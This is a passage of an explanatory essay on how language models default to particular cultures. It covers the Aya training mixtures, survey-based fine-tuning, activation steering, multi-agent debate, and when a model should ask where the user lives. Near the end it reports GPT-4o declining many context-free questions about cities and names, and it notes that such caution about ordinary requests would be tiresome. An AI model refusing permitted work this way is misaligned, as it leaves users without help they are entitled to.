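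The project's rules influenced the answers too. Contributors earned points on a leaderboard, and halfway through, the organisers added a quality score that encouraged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers then became noticeably longer. Contributors unsure how formal to be were told to imagine how they would expect a language model to sound. Many of them had probably used ChatGPT, so some may have imitated its style in languages that had no settled chatbot style yet.

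### What training on Aya achieved

*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) used this data to fine-tune mT5, a multilingual base model from Google with 13 billion parameters. The volunteers' pairs were only a small part of the final training mixture.

| Source | Share of training |
|---|---|
| Existing English datasets, translated | 47.5% |
| English ShareGPT prompts with answers from Cohere's own model, translated | 22.5% |
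| xP3x, a collection of older datasets reworded as instructions | 15% |
| Pairs from the Aya volunteers | 10% |
| Other public and reworded datasets | 5% |

About 70% of the training therefore used text translated from English, which tends to keep the assumptions of the original. Giving the volunteers' pairs more weight meant repeating them more often. Training drew 25 million examples in total, so even at a 10% share the model saw each of these pairs about 12 times. At 25%, it saw each one more than 30 times, and this version generally had the lowest average scores of the three mixtures tested. Üstün and colleagues attribute the low scores to the repetition rather than the quality of the pairs. If they are right, the project needed more writers, and finding them is much harder than changing the weighting.

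The researchers mainly compared the Aya model with a second copy of mT5, which they had tuned on xP3x alone. Both models covered 101 languages. Paid raters in seven languages preferred the Aya model's answers about three-quarters of the time (the paper gives both 75% and 77%). Both had the same base model, so the data must explain the gain, but the two mixtures differed in many ways. Answer length probably mattered a lot. A related model tuned on an earlier version of xP3 wrote answers averaging 49 characters, while the Aya model's averaged 310. When the researchers added the data sources one at a time, GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers improved at each step, including the last, which added the volunteers' pairs.

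The raters' preferences provide almost no evidence about cultural defaults, because their prompts came from Dolly and reviewers had removed any that depended on local knowledge, such as a question about why NFL football is called football. This was reasonable for comparing fluency across languages, but it also removed the questions most likely to reveal an American default.

A comparison with a model trained on Bactrian-X came closer, because it used prompts written by Aya volunteers. GPT-4 rated the Aya model's answers better 82% of the time on average in Arabic, Chinese, Telugu and Turkish, but in English it rated the Bactrian-X model's answers better 60% of the time. However, the two models were built on different base models, and nobody recorded which country the answers assumed. Veselovsky and colleagues found the 68-point gap in Bengali in another Aya model, with 8 billion parameters.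 Training a model in many languages evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use local facts by default.

### Training on survey answers

Surveys are a cheaper source of local opinion than new writers, and their respondents are more representative than volunteers. One example is CultureLLM, described in a review by Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026). Its developers took questions from the World Values Survey, generated reworded versions and trained a separate small add-on for each culture. The models did better on tasks such as detecting offensive language, but that is a different skill from giving people suitable advice when they haven't said where they live.

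The same review covers a preference-tuning experiment by Jinnai, in which a model tuned on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. This is further evidence that the content of the data matters more than its language.

Czolgowski and Iyasele's own study, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether training on some survey questions improves a model's answers to another. They used one test question, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. They divided respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model to answer 100 times as a member of each group. The distance between people's answers and a model's was

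W = (1/9) Σ_k |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

where F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. It equals the average number of points by which the answers would have to move to match, divided by the maximum of nine. For example, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education answered 10, but Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, answered 5 about 90% of the time. The distance was 0.365, or about 3.3 points on the scale.

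They then picked the five groups that each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. They trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, leaving out every question about religion. The table shows the average change in distance, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Groups | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
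|---|---|---|
| The five groups used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik's gain carried over to a question it had not seen in training. Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as a sign that it had learned how these Americans tend to answer surveys in general. The rest of the table suggests a simpler explanation, that Bielik started giving higher numbers for everybody, and the researchers themselves describe the change as a global upward shift. Such a shift would help with Slovaks, whose average answer of 6.4 is close to the Americans' 6.7, but hurt with Chinese respondents, whose average is 2.8.

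Qwen's results make it even less likely that the models had learned about particular cultures. After Qwen was trained on Chinese answers, its responses when it answered as an older Chinese man moved further up the scale, away from those of real older Chinese men. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model's small size or its earlier preference tuning may be the cause. But if answers rose whichever country the training data came from, the models may have learned a tendency to choose certain numbers, as Liu and colleagues' models partly did. Training another copy of Bielik on Chinese answers would help test this.

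The study also shows that averages can hide harm to some groups. Neither model's average distance changed significantly across the groups not used in training, because gains for some countries offset losses for others. Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American before training and all groups of older Chinese people afterwards.

One question and three countries are too few to judge this method in general. Training on each group's most common answer could also make the group look more uniform, as Ziaei found with survey data. Since every prompt named a country, the study can't show whether the training changed either model's default perspective.

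### Changing how a finished model answers

The easiest correction is to name the country in the prompt, but users must realise that the model might otherwise assume a different one. Developers would prefer a method that doesn't depend on the user. Veselovsky and colleagues tried activation steering, which other researchers have used to make models write African American English. They calculated a direction in the model's activations from prompts with and without a named country, then applied it to prompts that named none.

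The table shows how often the smaller Gemma 2 model chose the local option when the alternative was American.

| Country | No country named | No country named, with steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 91% |

Steering closed between a quarter of the gap (for France) and just over three-fifths (for Russia). A direction calculated only from questions about people's names also helped the model with questions about cities. A direction averaged from other countries helped somewhat, raising scores to between 64% and 69%. This suggests that developers could make a model's answers depend more on the language of the prompt without preparing a separate correction for each country.

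The first column shows that when the prompt named no country, Gemma's answers were closer to chance than to consistently American. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. Even in English, Gemma chose the American option only 60% of the time, compared with 90% when the prompt mentioned the United States. Part of the gap on such tests may therefore come from uncertainty about which country the question is about.

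Steering had fewer side effects than naming the country. Veselovsky and colleagues had Gemma write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and scored how similar the stories were, with higher scores meaning less variety. In Bengali, naming the country raised the score from 0.367 to 0.400, while with steering it was 0.359. A language model also judged the steered stories less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those from prompts that named the country. The researchers acknowledge that people from these cultures should check such judgements. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which ordinary users of commercial chatbots don't have.

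### A debate between five characters

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, instead tried to remove the cultural default from the answer. Their method has one model play five characters: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student in Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each character answers the user's question, then reads the other answers and revises its own, looking for common ground without giving up its own perspective. A final step merges the five revised answers into one, so the model writes 11 texts for every question.

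The test used 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese about food, festivals, manners and similar subjects. Other models judged whether each answer leaned towards a particular culture. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's English answers that various judges rated culturally neutral.

| Judge | Ordinary answer | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 21% |
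| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 11% |
| GLM4 | 99% | 99% |
| Average of eight judges | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Vote by a panel of judges with different cultural roles | 69% | 86% |

The judges clearly differed on what counts as a cultural lean. The improvement is largest when GPT-4o judges its own answers, while the debate makes the results worse when DeepSeek-R1 is the judge. The panel vote looks stronger, but it counted ties involving "no bias" as "no bias", which would tend to raise the score. Tan and colleagues also ran each test only once, to save money. The cultural roles do seem to matter, since a debate without them scored 59% with the panel, below GPT-4o's direct answers.

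A bigger problem is that an answer can score well by not reflecting any particular culture, which may not be what the user wants. In Chinese, 38% to 48% of answers without the cultural debate leaned towards East Asia, and 8% to 14% leaned towards the West. Tan and colleagues describe this as moving the bias instead of removing it, though they do not claim that neutrality is best for every task or user. Someone who asks in Chinese what to cook for a festival may well want a Chinese dish.

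### What the default should be

Better training or prompting can't settle what a model should do when it doesn't know where the user is. Following the language of the prompt is the easiest policy, and models already do this to some extent. The evidence that it helps with facts has become stronger. For *The Masked Advantage* (2026), researchers tested about 80 models in 13 locales and separated two effects of asking in the local language, which are that models are often less proficient in it but may find local facts more easily. In simplified form, their measure is

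knowledge gap = (L_local − E_local) − (L_general − E_general)

where L and E are scores in the local language and in English, on questions about local culture and on general questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on general questions in English and 60% in Swahili, and on local questions 60% in English and 50% in Swahili. Swahili looks worse by 10 points on the local questions. But it is worse by 20 points on the general ones, so the knowledge gap is −10 − (−20), or 10 points in favour of Swahili. The actual gap favoured the local language in nearly all settings, and the researchers suggest that better proficiency would let users benefit from it. This doesn't contradict the finding that fluency is not enough to give a model local values, since the study measured knowledge.

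The main objection to following the language is that a person's language is an unreliable guide to where they live and even less reliable as a guide to what they believe. A model that picks the most likely Spanish-speaking country will give many people the wrong inheritance law. With moral questions, the same policy becomes stereotyping. A woman who asks in Turkish about leaving her husband may live in Berlin, and her question doesn't reveal her views on divorce.

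Asking the user avoids this guesswork, but it can quickly become annoying. A simple rule is to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the chance that the model's best guess about the country is right, L is the harm from a wrong guess, and c is the nuisance of being asked. Suppose wrong legal advice is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary question. The model should then ask unless it is at least 98% sure of the country. If an oven temperature in the wrong units is only twice as bad as a question, it should ask only when it is less than 50% sure, and giving both units would be better still. Nobody has measured these costs properly. In Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt gave no cultural context. That is defensible when the question is which name is common "here", but a chatbot that was equally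 cautious about recipes would be tiresome.

A model could also offer several perspectives. Tan and colleagues report that their merged answers stayed concise, although length is the usual objection to this approach. The choice of perspectives is harder to justify. One planner in Amsterdam has to represent the whole West and one health worker in Nairobi all of Africa, and anthropologists criticise this kind of coarse grouping in culture benchmarks. A list of perspectives can also fail to answer the question. For example, a summary of how people in five regions view uncles may not help someone who wants to know what to say to an angry uncle tomorrow.

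The remaining option is for the developer to choose one standard and state it openly, so that users know what to expect and can ask for something else. For facts, this can simply mean saying that an answer describes American law. This is more contentious for values, because announcing an American default doesn't make it fair. Developers could instead consult the public, though someone would still have to decide which country's public. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study in which training on publicly sourced principles reduced social bias in nine categories and barely changed general knowledge scores.

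The best argument for some fixed standard is that local norms can harm people who live under them. Training a model to match a country's survey answers aims, at best, to reproduce the range of opinion there, and the majority usually influences the result most. If most respondents say that homosexuality is never justifiable, a well-matched model will tend to say so too, including to a gay teenager who asks for advice. A model that protects such users everywhere will sometimes contradict the majority view where they live, and some people will reasonably call that imposing foreign values.

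A developer can combine these options. A model could use the user's language or location to decide which facts apply, and ask about the user's priorities before giving moral advice. In Barkin's story, the chatbot could have asked how much staying close to the family mattered to the friend before it suggested cutting anyone off.
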